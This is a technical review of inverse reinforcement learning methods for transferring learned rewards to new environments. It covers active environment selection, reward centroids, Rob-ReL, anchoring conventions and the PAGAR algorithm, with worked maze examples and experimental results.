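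If the agent may design the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It builds an environment where the person can, in every state, either stay or move to a reference state with zero reward. It also adds a known amount to each state's unknown reward. If the person stays, the total must be at least zero, and if the person leaves, it must be at most zero. The agent then adjusts the added amounts and repeats. Each demonstration covers every state, so seven are enough to find rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are. In general, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but few real learners can design tasks this freely.

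When the agent has no control over the tasks, they may all be alike and reveal little about the reward, so Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. The agent keeps an ellipsoid containing every reward consistent with what it has seen, and acts on the reward at the centre. If the resulting loss exceeds ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws the smallest new one around the rest. The number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values. An agent that always sees the same task learns little about the reward, but it doesn't need to know more to do that task well. The method does require the person to notice every mistake.

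Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that chooses where to request a demonstration from a given set of environments, which may differ, for example, in the placement of obstacles. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and, for each environment, finds the policy with the lowest average regret across those rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average is highest.

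The three-state world shows how the rule works, although the rule's original formulation uses state-only rewards. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the expert wants to reach G or that the expert dislikes going right. In the original world, going left is best under both rewards, so the average regret is zero. In the swapped world, either choice loses 9 under one of the two rewards, so no policy can have an average regret below 4.5. The learner therefore requests a demonstration in the swapped world, which shows which reward the expert has.

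Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate their method with a maze that has three goals and some lava. In any one maze, the expert walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations never reveal the other two. By choosing new mazes, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds. The researchers prefer regret to plain uncertainty because it is wasteful to learn about states that no good policy would visit. If the highest average regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining possible rewards gives an optimal policy in every available environment, but they give no guarantee of how many demonstrations this takes.

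### Choosing by information

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give such a guarantee for soft-optimal experts. They measure the information an environment provides about a possible change to the reward by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to that change. This is zero for a shaping term. The learner adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far. An environment's information gain is the information it would add divided by the information already collected, taken in the direction of change where this ratio is largest. The gain is high if the environment is informative about a change that earlier demonstrations revealed little about.

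Their algorithm has two phases.

1. Warm-up: collect demonstrations from each available environment in turn, until the estimated reward is reliable enough to compute information gains.
2. Active phase: collect demonstrations from the environment with the highest estimated gain, fit the reward again to all the data, and repeat.

This choice always places the next demonstration where the learner's guarantee is weakest, because regret in an environment is at most its information gain times a constant shared by all environments.

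After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the highest regret in any available environment is at most of order d*·d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the environments can together reveal, and d* is a related number that also depends on how random the expert and the dynamics are. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this bound, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results imply that halving their bound takes about four times as many demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps taking environments in turn, the bound grows with the number of environments, because most of the demonstrations may come from environments with nothing left to reveal.

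For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that no amount of data can reduce. It covers reward changes that have an effect in the new environment but in none of the available ones, such as changes to the rewards for entering R2 from above or below in the six-cell mazes.

With the settings of the main experiments, meeting the warm-up condition would take more than ten million rounds. The experiments ran for 100, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative, and they spent a third of the rounds on the warm-up instead. They also tested a version that chose environments actively from the start, and it did better. On one type of training set, the worst regret was roughly 15 per cent higher with a warm-up of one third than with this version, and roughly three times as high when environments were taken in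 turn throughout.

### Results in unseen environments

The main experiments used problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner could draw on ten training environments with deterministic dynamics, and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. Villin and colleagues then measured each learner's highest regret across 1,000 new environments with random transitions. They built two types of diverse training set. In the uniform type, they aimed for every pair of environments to differ by a similar angle, and in the arbitrary type some environments were much more isolated than others. The figures are averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

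| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | Chosen environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, environments in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
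| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With uniformly diverse training sets, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several environments. Using them in turn reduces IRL's regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection lowers it only a little further. Active selection matters more when the environments are arbitrarily diverse. Using all ten in turn reduces regret by 4.77, and active selection reduces it by another 6.96.

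RIME, which runs a single policy in every environment, came fairly close to the best methods with uniformly diverse sets but did worse than cloning with arbitrarily diverse ones. This fits its reliance on experts who act similarly in different environments. The original ant experiment tested only GAIL's old policy, whereas Villin and colleagues appear to have trained a new policy on GAIL's signal in each environment. GAIL still did worst of all the methods they compared.

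The measured angles don't match the names of the training sets very well. Villin and colleagues aimed for a θ₂ of 45 degrees in the uniform sets but averaged only about 2, while the arbitrary sets averaged about 33. Every method did worse with the arbitrary sets, although the two-expert bound suggests they should have been more informative. But the bound covers only pairs, and ten environments can jointly resolve an ambiguity that each pair shares. Large pairwise angles evidently don't reliably predict how well a whole set will work.

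### Why one-environment IRL did worse than cloning

On both types of training set, learning a reward from a single environment's demonstrations and then training on it gave higher regret than cloning the expert. Villin and colleagues attribute the high regret to reward changes that can't be detected from one environment. That explains why the learned reward transferred poorly, but not why cloning did better with the same amount of data.

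The choice of reward probably explains it. An algorithm that returned the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, a reward that only teaches copying, would have matched a perfect clone. The algorithm in these experiments starts from a reward of zero and never moves in an undetectable direction, so it tends towards the smallest reward that fits, which need not be the right one. When the dynamics change, the errors in that reward assign value to actions whose consequences are now different. An agent that optimises the reward pursues that misplaced value, whereas a clone acts on outdated information without optimising anything.

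The true rewards in this experiment may also have favoured cloning. Each state-action pair had a randomly assigned reward that stayed the same in every environment. Actions were good in the source environment partly because of their immediate rewards, so a clone that copied them kept some of that benefit in the new environments. Cloning would have less of an advantage in a maze, where most moves earn no reward and are valuable only because of where they lead.

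### Learning from mazes with no solution

Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, with three goals of different value and a wait action. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60.

In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off all three goals, and the learner often chose these mazes. A soft-optimal expert who can't reach a goal but has room to move chooses evenly among the available actions. This shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward, which rules out many reward functions with hidden bonuses or penalties in those cells. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and reveals less about the cells it passes by. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that their rule generally favours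 environments the expert can solve.

Unsolvable mazes probably wouldn't be useful with human experts. The inference depends on the entropy bonus, which makes an expert choose at random when it has nothing to gain. Without the bonus, all policies would be equally good, so the expert could stand still or pace back and forth. A person might give up or keep pushing towards the nearest goal, and an algorithm that assumed a soft-optimal expert would then infer preferences that the person doesn't have.

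### What the methods assume

The same problem can arise in any new environment, because all of these methods assume that the expert has fully adapted to it. Suppose a person who wants to reach G in the three-state world keeps going left out of habit after the exits swap. The observer would find that u − w = 9 and conclude that the person dislikes going right and doesn't care about G. The observer's answer was ambiguous after the first environment, and it would now be wrong. The methods also assume that the expert's reward is the same in every environment, which is less plausible if the environments differ in ways the expert cares about.

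Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the expert's temperature, which measures how random the expert's choices are. Assuming the wrong temperature adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove, although the error is small if the mismatch is small. Their theory excludes perfectly optimal experts.

It also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. This did not restrict the reward in these experiments, because every state-action pair had its own feature. Giving each pair its own feature is feasible for a maze of 49 cells but not for a robot with continuous joint angles, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. Every time the learner adjusts the reward, it must also compute a new policy for each environment it has used, so the amount of computation grows with the number of environments.

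*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains robots on many demonstrations of related tasks and a few of the new one. A classifier learns what expert behaviour has in common across tasks, and a second reward term guides the robot back when it strays. In navigation and manipulation tasks with varying objects, table layouts and starting poses, the method succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time, on average 24.7 percentage points more than the strongest baseline for each task. This was not zero-shot transfer, because the robot had seen demonstrations of the target task. The variation was also mostly in the tasks and layouts rather than in the dynamics.

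## Choosing among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well

A learner that can't get demonstrations from a second environment must still act in the target, even though many rewards fit the demonstrations it has. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of choosing a policy into three rules. F denotes the feasible set, and Regret(π, r) denotes the regret of policy π in the target if r is the true reward.

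| Rule | The learner picks the policy π that minimises |
|---|---|
| Best case | the minimum of Regret(π, r) over all r in F |
| Worst case | the maximum of Regret(π, r) over all r in F |
| Average case | ∫ ω(r) Regret(π, r) dr, taken over F |

In the average-case rule, ω(r) is the weight given to each reward and acts as a prior belief about what experts want. In the best-case rule, a policy's smallest regret is zero if it is optimal for even one reward in F. The learner may therefore train on any reward that fits the demonstrations, as most IRL algorithms do, and the rule doesn't specify which one.

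### Three rewards and two exits

Rules for choosing among rewards disagree even in the three-state world with its exits swapped. The demonstrations fix u + w at 9, where u is the extra reward for choosing left and w is the extra value of reaching the goal G. After the swap, going left is better by u − w, which the demonstrations do not determine.

| Reward | u | w | Regret if the agent goes left | Regret if it goes right | Regret if it tosses a coin |
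|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert wants to reach G | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| The expert dislikes going right | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Some of both | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | | | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Average, with equal weights | | | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Under the best-case rule, the agent may take either exit, depending on which reward the algorithm returns. Under the worst-case rule, it chooses between the exits at random with equal probability, and under the average-case rule, it goes left.

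The average depends on which rewards are on the list. If the mixed reward had u = 3 and w = 6 instead, going right would be better on average, but the worst-case rule would still give each direction equal probability because it depends only on the extremes. Adding a reward with u = −91 and w = 100, which also fits the demonstrations, would raise the largest possible loss from going left to 191. The worst-case rule would then give going left a probability of only 4.5 per cent, however implausible that reward might be.

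### Why the set needs limits

The full feasible set contains rewards of any size. In the swapped world, u − w equals 9 − 2w, and w can be any number, so both exits have unlimited worst-case regret. Every policy then has the same worst-case regret, so the worst-case rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Weighting the rewards equally doesn't work either, because the integral in the average-case rule diverges.

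The usual remedy is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair. Lazzati and Metelli point out that it's unclear what bias this particular limit introduces. The size of the limit can largely determine which action is chosen. In the swapped world, with a limit of 1, no action can earn over 2 more than another, so u is at most 2, w is at least 7, and every remaining reward favours going right. If the limit were 10, the remaining rewards would range from favouring right by 49 to favouring left by 31, and the worst-case rule would go left 39 per cent of the time.

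The worst-case rule is also hard to compute in general, because it requires maximising a convex function. The PAGAR algorithm, described in the next section, uses a version of this rule.

### Training on the average reward

The average-case rule is easier to compute. A policy's return is linear in the reward, and the best achievable return doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks. Minimising average regret is therefore the same as training on the weighted average of the fitting rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. In the example above, the average reward has u = 5 and w = 4, so left is better by 1.

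Lazzati and Metelli object to the obvious choice of weights, a prior that gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, because it favours some expert policies before anyone has seen a demonstration. In their example, the agent can stay in one state or move to a second, where it has two actions and can never leave. When γ is close to 1, an optimal expert stays in the first state only if the reward for staying exceeds the rewards for both actions in the second. With three independent random rewards, this happens a third of the time, so the prior favours experts who leave by two to one.

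They replace it with a prior that gives every policy the same total weight. For a soft-optimal expert, it weights equally all rewards whose state values and advantages stay within fixed bounds. Equal totals matter less than they seem to, however. Once the demonstrations have revealed the expert's policy in every state, the average covers only rewards that fit that policy, and multiplying all their weights by the same factor doesn't change the best choice. What matters is how the prior spreads weight among those rewards, and many different spreads would give each policy the same total. (The totals do matter if an optimal expert leaves some states unvisited, because the fitting rewards then belong to several complete policies.)

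Cao and colleagues showed that every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert is λ log π(a|s) plus a shaping term built from the unknown state values V(s). The new prior spreads each V(s) uniformly from −C to C, so each averages zero. The shaping term therefore averages zero too, which leaves λ log π(a|s) as the centroid. Similar calculations give the centroids for the other two models of the expert.

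| Model of the expert | Reward centroid, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | The logarithm of the action's probability |
| Exponential rule on ordinary optimal returns | The same, minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability |
| Optimal | In visited states, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others; in unvisited states, 1 divided by the number of actions |

The centroids for the two random experts assume that the expert reaches every state.

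The soft-optimal centroid is the log-probability reward, which only trains an agent to copy the expert. For the other two centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the expert visited every state and the agent faces no budget constraint, the trained agent follows a policy that was optimal in the source, whatever the target dynamics. In these cases, choosing a reward by the average-case rule transfers only a policy. They acknowledge that the log-probability reward had already failed in Fu and colleagues' experiments, but defend it as the choice that minimises average error when nothing more is known.

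That defence depends on the prior. In the three-state world with λ = 1, the centroid has u = 9 and w = 0, so the agent goes left after the swap. An equally weighted average of all fitting rewards between −1 and 1 gives u of about 0.07 and w of about 8.93, so the agent goes right. The results differ because a reward of 1 per step in G adds 9 to w, whereas rewards for the first move can account for at most 2 of the 9. The prior that Lazzati and Metelli reject would lead to the better policy if the expert wanted to reach G, while theirs would if the expert disliked going right. No prior is neutral here, because a prior that is uniform over rewards is not uniform over values, and vice versa.

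### What the centroid does in a grid

In the six-cell maze with the gap moved to the bottom, the centroid for an optimal expert makes the agent push against the wall forever. The expert went up from L2 and right from L1, so each of these actions earns 1. Going right from L1 now leaves the agent in place, so it can keep earning 1 per step, for a return of 10. The detour through L3 and R3 earns only 7.63, because its first step differs from the expert's action and the next two earn 0.2 each.

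Lazzati and Metelli simulate a ten-by-ten grid where the target environment reverses the directional actions, so that "left" moves the agent right, but leaves "stay" unchanged. They compare the centroid's policy with the one whose state-action occupancy in the target is closest to the expert's in the source. Under both policies, the agent behaves similarly, trying to replay the expert's actions in the cells where the expert took them. The closest-occupancy policy gives more weight to cells that the expert visited often, while the centroid treats all visited cells equally. The simulations compare behaviour rather than regret under a true reward, so they show that the centroid leads to a form of copying but not whether the expert would have wanted it.

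The discount factor γ can change which of the expert's actions the agent replays. Suppose the expert took three steps right and then stopped, and the arrows are reversed in the new environment. With γ = 0.95, the agent following the centroid's policy walks to the cell where the expert stopped and stays there. With γ = 0.7, the agent earns more reward by staying near the start, where it repeatedly leaves the starting cell with the expert's action, which now moves it the wrong way, and returns.

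The centroids are easy to estimate because they depend only on which actions the expert took in which states. For an optimal expert, the estimate is exact once the recordings include every state the expert visits. But the calculation does not use the source dynamics, which are the only evidence about whether the expert valued an action for itself or for the states it led to.

### Measuring the uncertainty with Rob-ReL

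Another way to handle ambiguity is to calculate how much harm it could do. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) apply the worst-case rule to any use of a learned reward, including planning under new dynamics. For each use, they define a loss, choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and report that loss. If it is too large, the learner needs more information.

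The Rob-ReL algorithm addresses a narrower problem than producing a policy for the target. It only estimates how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown reward, using near-optimal demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. This feedback may come from environments with different dynamics, so the algorithm could use demonstrations from the source to compare two candidate policies in a target.

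1. From recordings of each policy, estimate how often it visits each state-action pair.
2. Explore the environments where experts gave demonstrations, to estimate their dynamics.
3. Among all rewards that fit the feedback, find the largest difference between the two policies' returns, M, and the smallest, m.
4. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as its worst-case error.

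Finding M and m is a convex problem because the difference between two fixed policies' returns is linear in the reward. Choosing a policy under the worst-case rule does not have this advantage.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within (M − m)/2 + ε of the true difference, and the reported error is within ε of (M − m)/2. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the number of recordings of each policy is of order SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The theorem requires at least one reward to satisfy all the feedback by a margin ξ. No reward can satisfy the requirement that the expert be exactly optimal by a positive margin, because no policy is better than optimal, so the theorem applies only if the learner allows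 the expert some regret.

In an illustration of Rob-ReL, a driver has unknown preferences for three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The algorithm compares always steering right with always steering left over five steps. Six pieces of feedback leave the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL outputs 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The worst-case error for an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback is 1.64. The true difference is 0.39, but the feedback doesn't establish which policy the driver prefers, because the range includes zero. The experiment used exact policies and dynamics, so it doesn't test how much data the method needs. For a problem of this size and ε = 0.1, SAH⁵/ε² is about 11 million, before the factor for ξ.

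For transfer, this kind of range is most useful when it excludes zero, because one policy is then better under every reward that fits the demonstrations. In the swapped three-state world, the three rewards in the table give a range from −9 to 9 for going left instead of right. The estimate would be 0 with a worst-case error of 9, which correctly indicates that the demonstrations don't determine which direction is better.

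### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same ambiguity, and they usually remove it with a convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a general version. They choose an anchor policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and require that

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state s,

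where the sum runs over actions. In words, the average reward in state s for someone following the anchor policy must be g(s). A soft-optimal expert's demonstrations leave one unknown per state, and this condition adds one equation per state, so exactly one reward remains.

The simplest anchor is a single action, such as "do nothing", with a reward of zero in every state. Setting r(s,a₀) = 0 for this action a₀ in Cao and colleagues' formula for the fitting rewards gives

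V(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′).

Fixing the reward for doing nothing (a₀) in every state gives linear equations with one solution for V, which then determines the reward for every other action. If the expert rarely does nothing in some state, −log π(a₀|s) is large there, so the other options must be worth much more. Another common constraint is that the rewards in each state add up to zero.

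Every choice of μ and g yields a reward that fits the source demonstrations perfectly, so no amount of data on the expert's choices in the source can show that an anchor is wrong. Hao and colleagues take the anchor as given and study the statistical errors that follow. They mention one way to base it on evidence, which requires data on outcomes as well as choices. If hospital records show patients' outcomes under standard care, and the same reward and treatment policy apply, the average outcome in each state measures g(s) directly.

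### When the anchor is wrong

In the six-cell maze, the true reward is 1 for every step in R2, including steps on which the agent stays. An anchor that assumes staying put earns nothing is therefore wrong in that cell. Solving the equations with this anchor gives a reward of 9 for entering R2 from above or below, −9 for leaving by those routes, and 0 for everything else. An expert with this reward would behave exactly like the real expert in the source maze.

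If the gap moves from top to bottom, the error is harmless because the agent takes the detour, receives the reward of 9 when it enters R2 from below, and stays there.

Suppose the top gap stays where it is and a second gap opens between L2 and R2. The best policy steps straight into R2 and stays, for a true return of 9. The learned reward gives nothing for entering R2 from the side, and it doesn't penalize leaving that way because moving left in R2 used to hit a wall. The agent therefore goes up, right and down into R2, collects a reward of 9, steps left through the new gap and starts again. Circling earns 21.2 under the learned reward, compared with 7.29 for taking the same route once and staying in R2. The true return from circling is 2.1, because the agent spends one step in four in R2.

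The same calculation works for any anchor. Let e(s) be the error in g(s), and let v(s) be the discounted sum of these errors along the path of an agent that follows the anchor policy in the source. The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a shaping term built from v. If P is the source transition law and P′ the target's, the part that can change behaviour in the target is

γ Σ [P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] v(s′).

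If the anchor is wrong by the same amount everywhere, v is constant and this sum is zero. Otherwise, the error matters where the new dynamics send the agent to states with different values of v. In the maze, v is −10 in R2 and 0 elsewhere, so only changes to the ways in and out of R2 matter. A designer who is unsure of an anchor could guess the likely errors and use this formula to check which changes in dynamics would be dangerous.

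Fixing one action's reward at zero in every state is most doubtful when the expert cares about the state itself. In medicine, if the reward for withholding treatment is always zero, an hour of untreated good health is worth no more than an hour of untreated illness. If doctors value health for its own sake, the method will include that value in the rewards for treatments that lead to health, and those rewards will be wrong if the treatments work differently in the target environment.

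### Estimating the reward and the policy together

Even with a correct anchor, the learner has to estimate the reward from limited data. The straightforward approach, which Hao and colleagues call modular, first solves the source equations for a reward, then freezes that reward and solves for the best policy in the target. If the first stage solves its equations only approximately, the error passes directly into the target reward.

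The coupled method solves both sets of equations in a single optimisation, with penalties for violating either. This helps it correct errors in the source solution. Suppose the source equation is x = 1 + 0.9x, whose solution is 10, and the first stage of a two-stage method stops early at x = 9. Substituting 9 into the right-hand side gives 9.1, a residual of 0.1. Dividing this residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, the amount missing from x. The coupled method can make this correction because it still has access to the source equation, but a two-stage method that has fixed x at 9 can't.

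Hao and colleagues show that, close to the solution, the coupled method behaves as if it had made such a correction. Let q be the estimated source values, b₁(q) the residual of the source equations and b₂ the residual of the target equations. Eliminating the source equations leaves the target condition

b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γP_μ)⁻¹ b₁(q) = 0,

where P_μ describes source transitions followed by an action from the anchor policy, and Π averages over that policy's actions. A small error in q changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so it has no first-order effect on the target.

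The correction can't fix errors in the estimated source dynamics. If the learner estimated the coefficient in the example as 0.89, both methods would approach 9.09, where the residual would be zero. The coupled method's advantage also disappears if the first stage solves its equations exactly, which is feasible when there are few enough states to list. The advantage should matter more with neural networks and other approximations. Hao and colleagues say that the coupled method won't perform better in every finite sample, since it solves a larger problem.

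The regret bound for each method is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound for the coupled method also requires the source data to cover the states that the best target policy visits.

They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. "No treatment" was the anchor action. The figures below are for 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps, averaged over ten datasets and ten training runs on each.

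| Target temperature | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

The coupled method cut the error in the estimated values by about 90 per cent but regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. The agent picks a treatment by comparing the values of the actions available in a state, so an error that shifts all the values in a state equally doesn't change its choice. Joint estimation would therefore be more useful for forecasting how well a policy will do than for finding a better one.

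Reward error was also a poor guide to regret. A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction had a squared reward error of 18.6 at the lowest temperature, compared with 5.6 for the modular method and 4.8 for the coupled method, but it had the same regret as the coupled method (0.168). All these scores are measured against the reward that the anchor selects, so they would look just as good if the anchor were wrong.

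## Matching the task instead of the data in gridworld navigation

A policy can do well under the reward it trained on and still fail at the expert's task. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the usual aim of IRL, which is to find the reward that best fits the demonstrations (data alignment). They argue that a learner instead needs a reward that separates policies that accomplish the task from policies that don't (task alignment). Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), keeps every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well and looks for a policy that performs acceptably under all of them.

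### Acceptable policies and task-aligned rewards

Zhou and Li define a task by the policies the learner can choose from, an order that ranks them, and a non-empty set of acceptable policies. The order may leave some pairs unranked, but every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which policies are ranked by their return under one reward and only the best are acceptable. "Reach R2 in nine episodes out of ten" is also a task, and many policies may be acceptable for it.

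Let U_r(π) be the return of policy π under reward r, and let U_acc(r) be the lowest return that any acceptable policy gets under r. The reward is task-aligned if

U_r(π) < U_acc(r) for every unacceptable policy π.

This requires much less than recovering the true reward. Suppose the task in the three-state world with swapped exits is to reach the goal G, and the agent can only go left or right. The demonstrations fix u + w at 9, and going right is the better choice under any reward with w greater than u. A reward with u = 4 and w = 5 therefore works as well for this task as the true reward, with u = 0 and w = 9.

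Returns depend on the dynamics, so whether a reward is task-aligned depends on them too. The shaped reward with u = 9 and w = 0 is task-aligned in the original world, where going left is acceptable, but becomes misaligned after the swap.

The expert's own reward can also be misaligned. Even if the policy it ranks highest is acceptable, it may rank an unacceptable policy above an adequate one. Zhou and Li therefore treat demonstrations as weak evidence about which rewards to consider, and they allow for rewards under which the expert does well but not best.

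### How the best-fitting reward can be wrong

A reward can fit the demonstrations and still mislead for several reasons covered in earlier sections, including ambiguity and changed dynamics. Zhou and Li add a shortage of demonstrations, which they treat as a kind of mismatch in dynamics because the transition frequencies in a small set describe an environment slightly different from the real one. For example, if the action "right" moves the agent right nine times in ten on a slippery floor, three demonstrations without a slip look as though they came from a dry floor.

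They then put this difference into Viano and colleagues' bound to get an upper limit on the resulting loss. The analogy is useful, but the proof has errors. It assumes that the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities is zero because the estimates are unbiased, but a distance can average zero only if it is always zero. The inequality in the proof also gets weaker as demonstrations are added, while the one in the stated result gets stronger. A designer therefore can't use the result to work out how many demonstrations are enough.

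An example in the paper's appendix illustrates the argument more directly. An agent must reach a goal state at least half the time. At the start, one action always leads there. The other leads to an intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.2, stays another step with probability 0.2, and otherwise misses the goal. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for being in the intermediate state and one for being in the goal.

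The weights that best fit the demonstrations in this example assign all the reward to the intermediate state and none to the goal. An agent trained on that reward always takes the second action and reaches the goal less than a quarter of the time. To reach the goal at least half the time, an agent must take the second action with probability no higher than 0.665.

### Keeping several rewards and training on the worst

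PAGAR measures how well a reward fits by the difference

J(r) = U_r(E) − max U_r(π),

where U_r(E) is the return of the recorded demonstrations E and the maximum covers all policies available to the learner. (Some versions include an entropy bonus.) It keeps every reward with J(r) at or above a threshold δ. With δ = −0.2, for instance, the best policy under a reward may outperform the demonstrations by up to 0.2. PAGAR then applies the worst-case rule from the previous section and picks the policy whose largest regret over the remaining rewards is smallest.

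Take three policies, of which A and B are acceptable and C is not, and two rewards.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under reward 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Return under reward 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Largest regret | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Only reward 2 is task-aligned, because under it C scores lower than both acceptable policies. Training on reward 1 alone produces C. PAGAR picks A, which isn't the best policy under either reward but is close to the best under both. If reward 2 weren't in the set, C would have no regret and PAGAR would pick it too.

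Whether reward 2 is in the set depends on δ. Suppose the expert follows A, and the few recordings happen to have a return of 0.95 under reward 1 and 0.85 under reward 2. The fits are −0.05 and −0.15, so standard IRL returns reward 1. Suppose there is also a reward 3, under which A and B get 0, C gets 1 and the recordings get 0.05. Its fit is −0.95.

| Threshold δ | Rewards kept | Largest regret of A, B and C | PAGAR picks |
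|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | C |
| −0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | A |
| −1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | C |

A strict threshold excludes the aligned reward, and a loose one admits rewards so far from the demonstrations that they outweigh it. In the appendix example, which uses a different scale and has a best possible fit of about 2.8, PAGAR keeps choosing the wrong action when the threshold δ is close to 2.8. It succeeds for any δ below 1.1, but someone who didn't know the task could not have found that figure.

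These choices assume that the agent must commit to one of the three policies. If it can choose at random, following A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time lowers the largest regret under rewards 1 and 2 from 0.2 to 0.18. Under the rule, the agent then sometimes follows C, the unacceptable policy, and whether the mixture is acceptable depends on how often the task allows C.

Zhou and Li justify the approach with a counting argument. Suppose there are 1,000 policies and 100 are acceptable. They keep every reward under which at most 50 policies, counting the expert's, do at least as well as the expert. They then look for a policy that ranks in the top 99 under every reward they kept. If at least one of those rewards is aligned, this policy must be acceptable, because an aligned reward ranks every unacceptable policy 101st or lower. Such a policy always exists, since the expert's policy qualifies.

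This last step can fail when the dynamics change. If the gap in the six-cell maze moves, the expert's old policy pushes against a wall and isn't acceptable, so it may rank far below the top 99 under the aligned rewards. A real policy class is usually infinite, so PAGAR replaces the count of better policies with δ.

### The algorithm

Calculating regret requires the best policy under each reward, which the learner doesn't have. PAGAR trains a second policy, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The protagonist is the policy the learner will eventually use.

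1. Run both policies in the learner's environment and record their trajectories.
2. Train the antagonist on the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using its own trajectories and the antagonist's.
4. Adjust the reward to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if it fits the demonstrations too poorly.
5. Repeat, then keep the protagonist.

For the third step, the algorithm weights each of the antagonist's actions by ξ, the protagonist's probability of taking it divided by the antagonist's. It clips these weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 so that a few unusual actions don't cause large updates.

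Zhou and Li found that subtracting one estimated return from the other in the fourth step gave very noisy results, so they instead compare the policies one state at a time. One of the two main terms they minimise is the average of (ξ − 1)r(s,a) over the antagonist's choices. If the antagonist goes left 80 per cent of the time in some state and the protagonist only 20 per cent, this average is −0.6 times the reward for left plus 0.6 times the reward for right. Minimising it raises the reward for left and lowers the reward for right, so the reward shifts towards actions the antagonist takes more often than the protagonist does. The other term makes the same comparison in states the protagonist visits.

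This shortcut has a weakness in navigation because both main terms average zero whenever the reward depends only on the state, even if the antagonist reaches the goal and the protagonist never does. In the example, both actions would have the same reward, so −0.6 and 0.6 would cancel. The derivation replaces the antagonist's advantages with the reward, which is exact for the log-probability reward that only trains an agent to copy. For a reward paid at a distant goal, this replacement leaves out the future value that makes one action better than another. An appendix lists two further terms. One compares total reward along the two policies' trajectories, so it can detect a lead even when the reward depends only on the state.

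The weight λ on the penalty for poor fit starts at 1,000. In the navigation tests, δ is a target for the loss of the underlying IRL method, where a lower loss means a better fit. After each round, the algorithm multiplies λ by exp(loss − δ). A loss 0.1 above the target raises the weight by about 10 per cent. A loss below the target lowers the weight, which gives the adversary more freedom.

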